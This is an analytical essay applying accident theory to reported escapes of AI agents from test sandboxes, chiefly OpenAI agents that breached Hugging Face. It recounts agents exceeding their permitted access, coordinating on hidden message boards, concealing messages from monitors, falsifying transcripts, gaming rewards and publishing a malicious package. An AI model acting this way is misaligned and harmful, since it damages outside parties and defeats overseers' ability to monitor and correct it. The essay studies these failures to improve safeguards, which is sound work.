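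Broader warnings came earlier. After o1-preview's workaround in 2024, the popular-science site ZME Science concluded that models like o1 would try to leave their environment if they thought it would help with a task. *AI models' loss of human control sparks 'told-you-so' moment* describes the reaction of researchers who had been giving warnings for years. Such warnings were reason to think an escape was possible, but OpenAI could not have learned from them which connection to close.

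Anthropic's experience suggests that incidents were harder to foresee when that meant predicting a model's behavior. Anthropic admits that it did not anticipate its own incidents through its pre-release tests. It had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted scope. But it had already described milder recklessness, such as an earlier Mythos model searching for users' credentials, so it knew about the tendency and underestimated how far it could go.

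### Hindsight

All these signs are easier to read now than they were in June. In a 1975 experiment by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, people who were told how a historical episode had ended rated that ending as more likely than people who weren't told. They were largely unaware that the knowledge had influenced them. Anyone who judges OpenAI today also knows the outcome and is open to the same bias.

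OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The Next Web reported this under the headline *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, but OpenAI didn't say that the breach could have been prevented. An earlier response might have been another repair like the one on 5 July, which overlooked the message board. Axios' headline, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), is more accurate.

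Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, calls the attack a "predictable result" of OpenAI's culture and "only one of 80 known incidents" in a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). How well that number supports his claim depends on when OpenAI learned of the incidents. If it knew about many of them before July, it should have expected more, but if it found most of them afterwards, they show only that its records contained evidence it hadn't yet found.

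OpenAI's spokesman replied that the lawsuit singles the company out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". That may be a fair complaint about unequal treatment, but it supports the claim that nobody could have foreseen the attack only if the other labs also identified the problem too late.

One way to limit hindsight bias is to rely on what people wrote or did before they knew the outcome. Irregular was already checking company names. OpenAI had designed controls against unauthorised traffic, and some of its staff had seen agents on the internet in May. This evidence is enough to call the four familiar failures foreseeable.

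California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had left their test environment, which leaves open whether staff understood those signs. Perrow would expect competent people in a complex system to miss a sign that makes no sense to them at the time. If staff understood the signs and carried on, his theory would not excuse them. OpenAI says only that the implications of the message board and the internet access "were not yet understood" when the tests resumed in July.

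### Downer's argument about the limits of knowledge

OpenAI could draw on the sociologist John Downer for a defence that doesn't depend on complexity or coupling. In *"737-Cabriolet"* (2011), he argues that some accidents, which he calls epistemic accidents, happen because engineers held a belief that was reasonable, well supported and wrong. His main example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost a large section of its roof over Hawaii in April 1988, killing a flight attendant. The aircraft's designers had expected a crack in its skin to open a small flap that would release the air pressure safely, but many tiny cracks had joined up instead.

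Downer argues that because no test reproduces real use exactly, engineers have to decide which differences matter, and they will sometimes decide wrongly however careful they are. One mistaken belief can be enough to cause an accident. Such accidents are more likely with new technology, because people have had less time to discover their mistakes. They are also likely to recur until someone corrects the belief, whereas the exact combination of failures behind a normal accident may never happen again.

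AI testing is new, and OpenAI's assumption that agents in separate sandboxes would work separately is a good candidate for a mistake of this kind. The assumption was reasonable in April, but by the end of May agents had disproved it, and some of OpenAI's staff had seen them do so. Downer's argument therefore applies much better to the first message board than to the second. It doesn't apply to Irregular's belief that its environments were offline, because nobody had tested that belief.

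People can also use the argument to excuse too much, since investigators can find a false belief behind almost any accident. Even the Aloha case is open to dispute, because the official investigators blamed the airline's maintenance programme for failing to find the damage.

### Relying on a service with unknown flaws

OpenAI could have assumed that Artifactory had flaws, though it couldn't have listed them because even the software's maker didn't know about them. In June, one flaw gave agents administrator rights. In July, agents found another that let them replace a trusted file with their own, and a third that let them run code inside the service.

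Repairing one flaw achieves little when several others remain. Suppose a service has eight unknown flaws, the number that JFrog credited to OpenAI, and agents have a 30% chance of finding each one during a series of tests. The chance that they find at least one is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%. Repairing one flaw lowers it to 1 − 0.7⁷, or about 92%. The 30% is invented, and not every flaw leads to the internet. But if the flaws are equally easy to find and agents find them independently, repairing one of eight cannot reduce the overall chance by more than an eighth. In July, OpenAI repaired one flaw and restricted the requests that agents could make, but it restarted the tests with the same product between the agents and the internet.

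Although OpenAI can be excused for not foreseeing how Artifactory would fail, since the flaws were unknown, it was still at fault for a design that depended on Artifactory never failing. OpenAI now accepts this, writing that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust". Ross McKerchar of Sophos, which sells security products, argued soon after the attack that security fundamentals three decades old still decide the outcome of such cases. He has a commercial interest in that view, but OpenAI reached much the same conclusion in its report.

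The anonymous OpenAI employee disagreed in part, telling Booth that nobody can "patch every single thing that a creative AI can do". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a nonprofit, also expects even the best practices may not be good enough. They may well be right about future models. But being unable to find every flaw is a reason to remove connections, because an agent cannot use a flaw in a service it cannot reach.

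### How much time there was

The dated events in OpenAI's report make it possible to measure how long people had to act.

**Time available at different stages**

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May: agents first reach the internet through Artifactory | 11 July: agents first extract Hugging Face's production secrets | 46 days |
| 27 June: OpenAI's alert about agents scanning its network | The same extraction | 14 days |
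| 8 July: agents regain internet access after the restart | The same extraction | A little over 3 days |
| 10 July: an agent finds Hugging Face credentials | The same extraction | 19 hours |
| 11 July: the extraction | Agents post the secrets on their message board | 26 minutes |
| 11 July: the extraction | 19 July: the alert that led to the shutdown | 8 days |
| 19 July: that alert | OpenAI begins to stop the tests | 5½ hours |
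| Claude Mythos 5 publishes its malicious package | PyPI removes it | About 1 hour |

OpenAI as an organisation had those 46 days to respond, but probably nobody who both understood the danger and had the authority to act had that long. The team that saw forbidden internet access in late May would have had to tell the people who ran Artifactory or handled security incidents.

The 14 days are stronger evidence, because by then responders had investigated and knew that agents were using Artifactory to communicate and move around the network. Stopping that run would not have been enough, since the attack came from runs that OpenAI launched later. But the company had another opportunity a week later, when its hacking tests were suspended after it took Artifactory offline on 5 July. The tests resumed on 7 July, and nothing in the published account suggests that waiting longer would have been dangerous.

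The eight days are only partly damning, because Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and OpenAI could have shortened the attack only by acting within about two and a half days. The following six days mattered more to OpenAI, because keys and code that agents had left behind helped others take over its research cluster on 19 July. According to California's complaint, OpenAI has said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's technical report instead describes an internal alert that led OpenAI to contact Hugging Face. Either way, the company reports no alert about the attack while it was under way.

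In the Irregular cases, there was plenty of time to step in before a model did harm. The earliest of the four Anthropic incidents dated back to January. Anthropic began looking on 23 July and had found the first three by the next day, which suggests that the incidents went undetected for so long because it had not looked for them earlier.

### Stopping a run and undoing an escape

The pause in early July supports the view that a test platform is loosely coupled. The sudden halt on 12 July supports it only partly. The halt slowed the attack, but the remaining agents carried on with credentials that others had already stolen. Late that day they joined Hugging Face's private network, and early the next morning they downloaded its source code.

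The agents also worked much faster than people could review their actions. Wijk and colleagues found that within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task. Once agents controlled some of Hugging Face's servers, those machines checked for new instructions every five seconds. When one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, another posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

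Under its new rules, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect something worrying. It expects staff to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem in another 30 minutes. A one-hour response would have been too slow to keep Hugging Face's secrets off the message board or the malicious package off outside systems. But agents spent three days on the internet before the extraction. Even without following each command, someone could have prevented it by noticing during that time that agents were online.

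*When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, thinks OpenAI relied too heavily on an assessment made at the start of the test. He would reassess the risk whenever an agent gains a new ability during a long task, and decide again whether to continue. Two obvious times to do this would have been when the agent gained internet access and when it first obtained a working stolen credential.

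Stopping a test is also easy only for people who have the means to do it. Responders probably spent part of the five and a half hours on 19 July working out what had happened. But OpenAI is now building a tool to find and halt tests of a given type across the company, which suggests that this was difficult in July. OpenAI's platform was therefore more tightly coupled than it needed to be, in a way that managers can change.

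### Verdicts on the three kinds of escape

OpenAI's breakouts come closest to being normal accidents, but none clearly qualifies. The compromise of Artifactory in June was the hardest to foresee, because agents that were not supposed to know about one another combined a shared login with a flaw nobody knew about. Yet it went on for more than a week, and OpenAI recovered before it led to any known harm outside the company. The attack on Hugging Face became very hard to contain once agents had the production secrets, but by then OpenAI had already seen much the same combination of failures in the same service.

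The Hugging Face attack was therefore probably not a normal accident in the strict sense. This depends heavily on what OpenAI's staff understood in May and June. If the signs could reasonably have looked like one minor nuisance among hundreds, Perrow's case would be much stronger. The takeover of the research cluster on 19 July is harder to excuse, because Artifactory had already been compromised twice and agents used a publicly known flaw to get from the service to the machine it ran on.

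The open-path incidents were almost certainly not normal accidents, because people could have foreseen the danger and had months to find the connection. The misunderstanding between Irregular and its customers doesn't explain why nobody checked the environment against the prompt, which told the model it was offline.

AISI knowingly accepted a risk but underestimated it. It could foresee some misuse of the internet access, though perhaps not that an agent would invent people to defend malicious code. Staff stopped the activity less than an hour after learning of it. The OpenAI agents that wrote on public wikis were active for weeks, so a shortage of time doesn't explain that case either. It is less certain whether OpenAI should have foreseen what they did, because the company has published little about what it expected them to do with their web access.

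## Do more safeguards make escapes rarer?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Irregular all responded to the escapes by adding safeguards. High-reliability theorists would expect this to help, because the organisations they admire depend on redundancy, or having more than one way to prevent the same failure. On an aircraft carrier, for example, people at several stations check each setting of the landing equipment. Perrow was more doubtful, because each added safeguard makes a system more complex and may interact with other parts in unplanned ways. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* mentions the Fermi nuclear reactor, where an emergency safety device broke off and blocked coolant from reaching the core.

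Scott Sagan, a political scientist whose work on nuclear weapons Perrow welcomed, developed this objection in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the September 11 attacks, experts urged the United States to post more guards at its nuclear sites. Sagan warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure. One disloyal guard might defeat all the others, guards might do less because they expected colleagues to cover for them, and managers might take more risks because they felt protected.

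### When safeguards fail together

A common-cause failure is one event or weakness that disables several safeguards at once. In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded in flight, and fragments of it cut through all three hydraulic systems for the aircraft's controls. Each system had its own pumps and fluid, and the industry had considered it impossible to lose all three.

A small calculation shows how much a shared cause matters. Suppose an agent can escape only if two safeguards both fail, and each fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail 1 time in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables both. Engineers call this fraction β, as the chipmaker Analog Devices does in its equations for redundant safety systems. If *p* is the chance that one safeguard fails, the chance that both fail is

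βp + ((1 − β)p)²

where βp covers the shared causes and the squared term covers separate failures that happen to coincide. With β = 0.1 and *p* = 0.01, this comes to 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 1 in 925. The shared cause makes an escape almost eleven times as likely.

**How often every safeguard fails, if each fails 1 time in 100**

| Number of safeguards | No shared causes | A tenth of failures disable all of them |
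|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |

When safeguards share a cause of failure, adding a third provides almost no extra protection. Keeping two and making them more independent would help much more. If only 1% of their failures had a shared cause, both would fail together about 1 time in 5,050.

These numbers are only illustrative. *Common-Mode Failures in Redundancy Systems* (Watson and Edwards, 1979), a study of the nuclear, aviation and chemical industries, reported that people generally had difficulty assessing how much such failures matter. No one has published an estimate of β for evaluation sandboxes. The failure rate of a single safeguard also varies, since a barrier that stops one model may not stop a more capable one.

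In this calculation, an extra safeguard may be useless but never does harm. Sagan's stronger claim requires a safeguard that can cause an accident by itself. In a passage that Farnam Street quotes, he gives the example of jet engines and assumes that 40% of engine failures destroy the other engines too, for instance by starting a fire. If each engine also fails on 1 flight in 100 and a plane can fly on one engine, a plane with one engine crashes on 1 flight in 100, a plane with two on about 1 in 125, and a plane with three on about 1 in 84. Adding a second engine makes the plane safer, but adding a third makes it more dangerous than a plane with one. Sagan writes that Boeing used a similar analysis when it chose two engines for the 777.

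Artifactory is the closest example in the public record of a safeguard causing an accident, because the agents escaped through it. OpenAI should therefore have counted the service as a source of danger as well as a protection. But the escape doesn't show that OpenAI would have been safer without Artifactory, since direct access to public package collections would have put agents on the internet without any hacking.

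The record contains other shared weaknesses. One set-up fault at Irregular exposed the tests of four developers. OpenAI kept the credentials for its monitoring sensors with hundreds of other secrets, so the break-in on 19 July threatened both the systems and the sensors that monitored them. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents disabled the sensors.

Scorers, monitors and investigators also depend on the record of what an agent did. Agents had falsified parts of some transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, but OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The transcripts and logs may be different kinds of record. If they are the same kind, a single method of falsification could defeat every safeguard that relies on it.

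### Expecting someone else to check

Sagan's second mechanism, which he calls social shirking, applies to people but not to machines. A guard who knows there are other guards may relax.

The Irregular incidents are consistent with this. Each developer could have tested the connection itself, and each may have assumed that Irregular had done so. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company's security work in the spring had overlooked evaluations, especially third-party ones. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live, but it generally just ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. That shows a gap but not its cause. To establish shirking, investigators would need to find someone who skipped a check because they thought another person or company had done it, and no published account describes such a case.

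The evidence from OpenAI is also indirect. OpenAI now plans to specify which teams must respond to an incident and who may pause a run or approve restarting it. This may mean responsibility was unclear before, but a company might write such rules after any serious accident.

A second person can also weaken a safeguard by overruling it. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed valid warnings from its automated monitors about flawed training tasks, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. OpenAI's on-call staff treated the alert of 27 June in much the same way. If a monitor catches 90% of problems and a reviewer upholds 80% of its correct warnings, together they stop 72%, fewer than the monitor would stop alone. Reviewers are still necessary because monitors raise false alarms, but this arrangement does not provide two layers of protection.

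Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist, responded to Sagan's paper by objecting that nobody knew how strong these effects were. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), he reworked one of Sagan's examples. Sagan had assumed that a lone guard is 75% effective and that each additional guard lowers everyone's performance by 15 percentage points. Two guards together are then 84% effective, but six are useless. Bunn instead assumed that each new guard lowers the others' performance by 15% of its current level. The force is then most effective with five guards, at about 92%, and slowly gets worse as more are added. Bunn considered this more plausible because many sites employ large numbers of guards, but he had no data to prove it. He also pointed out that a larger force can require two people to be present for critical tasks.

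A later simulation, in Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008), supported part of Sagan's argument. It found that common-cause failures could make extra guards counterproductive and that shirking made this worse. Overcompensation, Sagan's term for taking more risks because one feels protected, did not make extra guards counterproductive. The simulation doesn't answer Bunn's objection, because a simulation can only show what follows from its assumptions.

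Bunn recommended mock attacks to measure how well guards perform. He warned that guards usually know when they are being tested, which could hide any shirking. A developer could similarly stage a harmless escape without telling the staff on duty, then record who noticed and who acted.

### Taking more risks behind a barrier

Sagan thinks overcompensation explains the decision to launch *Challenger* better than Vaughan's account does. Each joint in the shuttle's boosters had two O-rings, a primary and a backup. The night before the launch, four senior managers at Thiokol dropped their support for a delay after a NASA official reminded them of the backup. They had not considered that the cold could weaken both rings. If Sagan is right, their trust in the backup led them to accept a risk they might otherwise have refused.

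OpenAI shows possible signs of this. It says it had "tested and validated" the sandbox. Inside it, the company ran models without their usual restrictions and let some of them reason for far longer than it allows for customers. It also restarted its hacking tests in July after repairing Artifactory, perhaps because staff thought the repair had made the tests safe.

A sandbox is meant to let people do things that would be dangerous outside it. Removing a safeguard because another is in place is overcompensation only if total risk rises or people misjudge how good the remaining safeguard is. OpenAI did misjudge its sandbox, but we don't know whether it would have run more cautious tests in a weaker one, and it hasn't published its reasons for restarting in July. The escapes provide less evidence for overcompensation than for Sagan's other two mechanisms.

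### The safeguards that were not running

The escapes are weak evidence against redundancy, because many of the developers' safeguards were not in use. OpenAI's tests lacked four protections that it uses elsewhere:

- classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests
- a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before its task, that tells it to stay within bounds
- "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen
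- monitors that read the agents' written reasoning

OpenAI had used the monitors on much of its training and most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not on these tests, where it relied mostly on one barrier. Anthropic likewise concluded that it had been relying largely on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment.

OpenAI has since built a test that measures how often a model attacks computer infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. It reports that this rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the harness and system prompt from OpenAI's commercial products. Such a large effect from a simple change suggests that the missing safeguards mattered.

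The result is preliminary. The phrase "can fall" may describe the best case, and OpenAI gives neither the original rate nor the number of runs. It also changed the harness and the prompt together, so outsiders can't tell which change helped. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the models still solved as many tasks, which matters because the test is meant to measure the most they can do.

Even a hundredfold reduction in attacks on infrastructure may not prevent them all in a large test. If agents attacked in 1 run in 10 before the change, they would do so in 1 in 1,000 after it, or about ten times in 10,000 runs. When agents can share what they find, others may be able to repeat a single success.

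OpenAI also tried auto-review on transcripts from the Hugging Face attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript. The protection this gives depends on what happens after a flag. Suppose the reviewer misses one dangerous action in ten, independently each time. If flagged actions are blocked but the agent can keep trying, it has an 88% chance of getting at least one dangerous action through in twenty attempts. If the first flag ends the run, that chance is 10%.

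### Testing a monitor after the event

OpenAI says that if its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. If staff had stopped the tests then, they would probably have prevented the attack.

This result may overstate how well the monitors work, because OpenAI says that for its reviews of past runs it specifically improved their ability to catch the kinds of behaviour that occurred in the attack. In June, nobody would have known to look for messages hidden in folder names. OpenAI's claim is also about the system it uses now, so it doesn't show what the monitors it had in July would have caught.

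A monitor can also catch everything if it raises enough alarms, and OpenAI doesn't report how many false alarms this system would have produced. If it wrongly flagged 1% of 20,000 agents, staff would have had to deal with 200 false alarms. Irregular points out that false alarms are an especially serious problem in hacking tests.

An alert also doesn't stop a run, as the one in June showed. A better monitor might have made the danger clearer to OpenAI's staff, but the retrospective test can't show what they would have done.

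A fairer test would fix the monitor's settings first, then run it on incidents its designers had not studied and on a large number of ordinary runs. AISI's test of its monitor for cheating was more limited. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cases that staff had identified by hand, but still described its counts as lower bounds. Good results on July's models may also not last. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

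### What the companies changed

A fix can remove a hazard, separate parts of a system so that a failure in one doesn't spread, or add another layer of protection. Adding a layer is usually the easiest, but Sagan's objections apply most strongly to it.

**Fixes adopted or planned after the escapes**

| Organisation | Fix | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Removed Artifactory from its sandboxes and barred high-risk runs from direct or indirect internet access, apart from a service that supplies stored copies of web content | Removes most of a hazard |
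| OpenAI | Rewards models in training for recognising broken tasks and stopping safely | Reduces a hazard |
| OpenAI | Runs high-risk code in virtual machines, with separate network controls for each sandbox and for the wider cluster | Separates parts and adds a layer |
| OpenAI | Monitors reasoning in all training and tests that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Adds a layer |
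| Anthropic | Asks outside testers to close internet access by default, verify this before every test and confirm that tasks are solvable | Removes hazards |
| Anthropic | Moved its high-risk hacking tests to stronger sandboxes | Separates parts |
| Anthropic | Built a classifier that blocks an escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person | Adds a layer |
| Anthropic | Asks outside testers to write prompts that forbid internet access instead of saying there is none | Adds a layer |
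| Irregular | Disabled the faulty test and plans to recheck invented names before each run | Removes hazards |
| Irregular | Expanded human review and set up a team to challenge its own assumptions | Adds a layer |
| Irregular | Plans to document each test's set-up with its customers | Adds a layer, if customers check it |

AISI made similar changes. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring and a reassessment of how the institute designs its tests.

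Removing Artifactory was probably OpenAI's most valuable fix for the route its agents took. The separate network controls should also help if they are independent. If the same team configures both with the same software, one mistake could disable both. OpenAI now says that safeguards must be "independent of one another", but it hasn't published enough detail for outsiders to judge whether they are.

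Anthropic's request that testers verify the network before every evaluation may prevent more escapes like Irregular's. A safeguard that fails unnoticed gives no protection until someone finds and fixes the fault. Suppose a network block fails about once in ten years. With yearly checks, a fault lasts six months on average, so the block is missing about 5% of the time. With monthly checks, that falls to about 0.4%. Analog Devices describes a similar problem in electronic systems, where undetected failures can build up until redundancy adds little protection.

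Some of the added layers also address Sagan's worry about shirking. OpenAI is working on a way to end a test automatically if the people it alerts don't respond within a short time. The test would stop even if each of them assumed someone else was dealing with it.

Using monitoring during training carries its own risk. If a model earns a lower reward whenever a monitor catches it, training may teach it to avoid being caught instead of to behave well. Anthropic says it modified the classifier it uses in training to avoid encouraging this, but gives no results showing whether the modification worked. An evasive model would be a clear example of what Perrow and Sagan feared, because the safeguard itself would have made later escapes harder to detect.

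Neither company has removed internet access from all its work. OpenAI may still allow lower-risk research to fetch live web pages, case by case. Anthropic accepts that some hacking tests need a connection, and says it will work with outside testers to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes out of bounds. Because those tests will leave the connection open on purpose, they will depend on prompts, monitors and people ready to stop a run.

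## Can AI developers and testers learn from near misses?

The safeguards that OpenAI, Anthropic and Irregular added after the escapes address failures that somebody had already discovered. High-reliability theorists expect a good organisation to discover its failures while they are still small. A near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, gives it a chance to do so. If organisations regularly fail to learn from near misses, Perrow's case is stronger, because care and discipline can't prevent accidents that nobody has learned to expect.

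Scott Sagan used near misses to test both theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), his study of the American nuclear weapons system.

### False alarms in 1962 and 1979

Sagan searched declassified records for near misses and found a much more worrying history than the system's safety record suggested. The United States had kept thousands of nuclear weapons ready for use for decades, and none had detonated by accident. The armed forces also had much of what high-reliability theory recommends, including ample money, disciplined staff and several sources of warning, so the system at first seemed to support the theory.

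One of his cases comes from 28 October 1962, the last day of the Cuban missile crisis. That morning, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported that a missile from Cuba would hit near Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. They had been running a test tape that simulated such a launch when a real satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. The centre that normally told them when to expect satellites had taken on other work because of the crisis, and overlapping radars that might have revealed the mistake were not operating. The alarm ended when 9:02 passed without an explosion.

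In November 1979, the computers of NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a large Soviet missile attack. Data from a test scenario had got into the live warning system. Fighter aircraft took off before officers established that the attack was not real. Another false alarm had a different technical cause, but in both cases a simulation had mixed with the information that people relied on to detect a real war. NORAD built a separate site for such testing only after the second of these alarms. The alarms closely resemble what happened in Irregular's tests, although there Claude Mythos 5 made the opposite error and treated real systems as simulated ones.

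Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better, and he identified four obstacles to learning. Feedback is ambiguous because people can treat a harmless false alarm as either a failure or proof that the safeguards work. Leaders have political reasons to blame an operator instead of a design they approved. Staff who expect blame report events inaccurately or not at all. Secrecy stops one unit's lessons from reaching other units that run the same risk.

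A high-reliability theorist could reply that all of these alarms ended harmlessly, often because somebody checked a second source. Sagan thought luck had played a large part. It is hard to settle that disagreement from the nuclear record, because nobody can rerun the morning of 28 October to see how often it ends well.

### OpenAI's early signals

OpenAI's staff noticed agents using a message board in late May and again on 27 June, but the leaders who dealt with the compromised package service in early July did not know this.

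The agents' habits may have been fairly well known among researchers. Wijk and colleagues interviewed nine of them, and several said that the models involved had tended to create improvised, unauthorised message boards since at least May. These researchers may have worked this out only after the attack. If they knew earlier, the company's problem was that research staff had no route for passing such information to the people responsible for security.

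Another signal shows how ambiguous a near miss can be. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, describes the internal model that OpenAI shut down after it left its sandbox. The model was told to post its results only to an internal channel, but it spent about an hour finding a weakness so that it could post them publicly. According to OpenAI, the weakness had existed before, but earlier models gave up when they met the same obstacle.

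Those abandoned attempts showed only that the models had stopped trying, although anyone who saw them could reasonably have concluded that the sandbox was secure. A more persistent model then got through the same sandbox, and OpenAI was deliberately making its models more persistent. A useful record of near misses would therefore include how long an agent tried and why it stopped, as well as whether it got out.

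METR recommended something similar soon after the Hugging Face attack. According to The Decoder, it wanted AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. With a log, the same person at OpenAI could have seen the observations from both May and June, although OpenAI could not have used it to predict which flaw agents would use next.

### Anthropic's uneven record

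Anthropic acted on some small failures well before the summer. In February it noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that never mentioned one, and adding disclaimers to game a reward for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the practice tasks before continuing. In April it stopped all changes to its main training tasks for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems such as reward hacking or broken set-ups, and put those back only after repairs.

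These are the best examples in the public record of the habit that Weick and Sutcliffe call preoccupation with failure. Nobody outside Anthropic had been harmed, and both decisions delayed work on an important product. The company also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that spring. But the examples come from Anthropic's own account, which it published after its escapes, when it had a reason to show that it had been careful.

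However, Anthropic overlooked evaluations in the spring effort and didn't find the January break-in until August. An organisation can evidently learn quickly in one department while evidence of a more serious failure goes unread in another.

In July, OpenAI disclosed an accident. The disclosure led Anthropic to check for failures of its own, and it found some. High-reliability theorists hope for this kind of learning between companies. Anthropic then encouraged other laboratories to carry out similar reviews.

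Anthropic's follow-up found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox in the company's recent internal tests, but it did find various set-up errors that models had used without compromising anything outside. The company now asks outside testers to have the model try to escape before a run begins, without internet access and under close supervision, and to instruct it to stop and report if it succeeds. This deliberately produces near misses while people are watching for them.

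### How long it took to find out and tell the public

**Delays before discovery and disclosure**

| Case | From the event to its discovery | From discovery to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face attack | About 9 days | About 1 day |
| AISI: out-of-scope actions | Up to 3 days | 1 week |
| Anthropic: first three incidents | Three to four months for the earliest | 6 days |
| Anthropic: fourth incident | About seven months | Between one and six weeks |
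| Google: three break-ins | About two months | At least seven weeks |

OpenAI's discovery in the table is its recognition that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face had already found the intrusion and announced it.

In most of these cases, the organisation took much longer to discover the event than to publish it, so secrecy was a smaller obstacle than the failure to look. Rules that require prompt disclosure would have done little about the January incident, because the disclosure period would have begun only in August.

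IST judged AISI's report the most comprehensive of the early disclosures "in both form and rigor". AISI reconstructed its worst case step by step. Deciding to publish was easier for AISI than it would have been for a company, because AISI doesn't sell models, but the report was still embarrassing for a body that tests other developers' models. IST also noted that the disclosures varied in detail, and asked what a standard form should contain and what the test prompts had said.

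Google is the clearest exception to the pattern. Willison recounts that Google knew in July that Gemini had entered three companies' systems, but disclosed this only on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked. Google said the cases didn't warrant disclosure because the model had caused no harm and in each case had stopped once it determined that the company was real. Meta's case also became public through the press, in a report by *The Information*.

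Google's reason would rule out disclosing almost any near miss, since a near miss is by definition an event without serious harm. It is encouraging that the model stopped all three times, but this is weak evidence that it would do so reliably. A model that carries on in 63% of such situations would still have about a 5% chance of stopping all three times (0.37³ ≈ 0.05), if each decision is independent.

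An airliner crash in 1974 showed the danger of keeping reports of near misses within one company. That December, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a hill in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. In 1976 the American authorities started a confidential reporting system, run by NASA, so that such warnings could reach the whole industry.

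Google's silence probably did less damage, because Irregular had already begun telling its customers about the shared fault in late July. But other developers did not learn how a model had behaved when it faced the same kind of fault. They might have wanted to know that it had stopped, and what it had detected that made it stop.

METR responded differently to its own, much smaller incidents, which were attacks by outsiders rather than escapes. On 31 August, METR (2026) reported that attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models and had later tried and failed to get internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believed they had reached nothing sensitive, but it treated both events as near misses and spent more on security. It had also made an initial check of its own evaluations and found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties.

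Publishing near misses can make a careful company look worse than a careless one. Suppose a company has 100 near misses in a year and staff report 10% of them. The next year, it has only 50 and persuades staff to report half of them. Its published count rises from 10 to 25. California's attorney general cited 80 known incidents against OpenAI, and a company that expects its count to appear in a lawsuit has a reason to count less carefully.

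### Replaying a near miss

AI developers have one advantage over Sagan's generals, which is that they can replay an incident many times. Without its replays, Anthropic might have thought its internal research model stopped because of good character instead of luck.

Replaying an incident requires both the model and people who are allowed to use it. After OpenAI's persistent research model attacked another company, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model, and told Wijk and colleagues that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was an understandable precaution, but it meant that nobody could test how often the model would have behaved the same way, or which change in its circumstances would have stopped it. OpenAI may be able to decrypt and reactivate the model for a supervised experiment.

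The agents also created a form of faulty reporting that Sagan didn't have to consider. They falsified parts of their records, and the AI models that helped read those records were sometimes too lenient toward the agents. One model's review didn't make clear that an agent's proposed change to Hugging Face's source code was malicious and deceptive. A second model's review suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

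Wijk and colleagues caught that error, as well as a reviewing model that had missed a large amount of data and another that had invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They expect that they missed other mistakes. A company that relies on similar models to sort thousands of near misses could repeatedly receive summaries that are reassuring but wrong.

### The terms set for outside investigators

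An outside investigator can help reduce problems of blame and secrecy because it has less reason to protect the organisation. According to The Decoder, METR said before its work at OpenAI that a full investigation might take weeks or months. The investigators would need to run every model involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. They would ask what caused the behaviour and whether the company's planned remedies would address that cause.

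OpenAI agreed to something much narrower on 29 July. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July and seven questions, concerning:

- which models took part
- what instructions they had
- what they did
- how they reasoned
- whether they concealed their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the ExploitGym test had contributed

OpenAI had asked for the last of these. The terms excluded whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, how well the safeguards had worked, and how OpenAI had investigated the problem and planned to fix it.

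The period chosen for investigation excluded the observations in late May and the takeover of OpenAI's research cluster on 19 July. The investigators saw only one transcript from before OpenAI replaced its package service on 6 July. They could explain in detail how the agents behaved but had no mandate to find out why the company had learned so little from its earlier signals.

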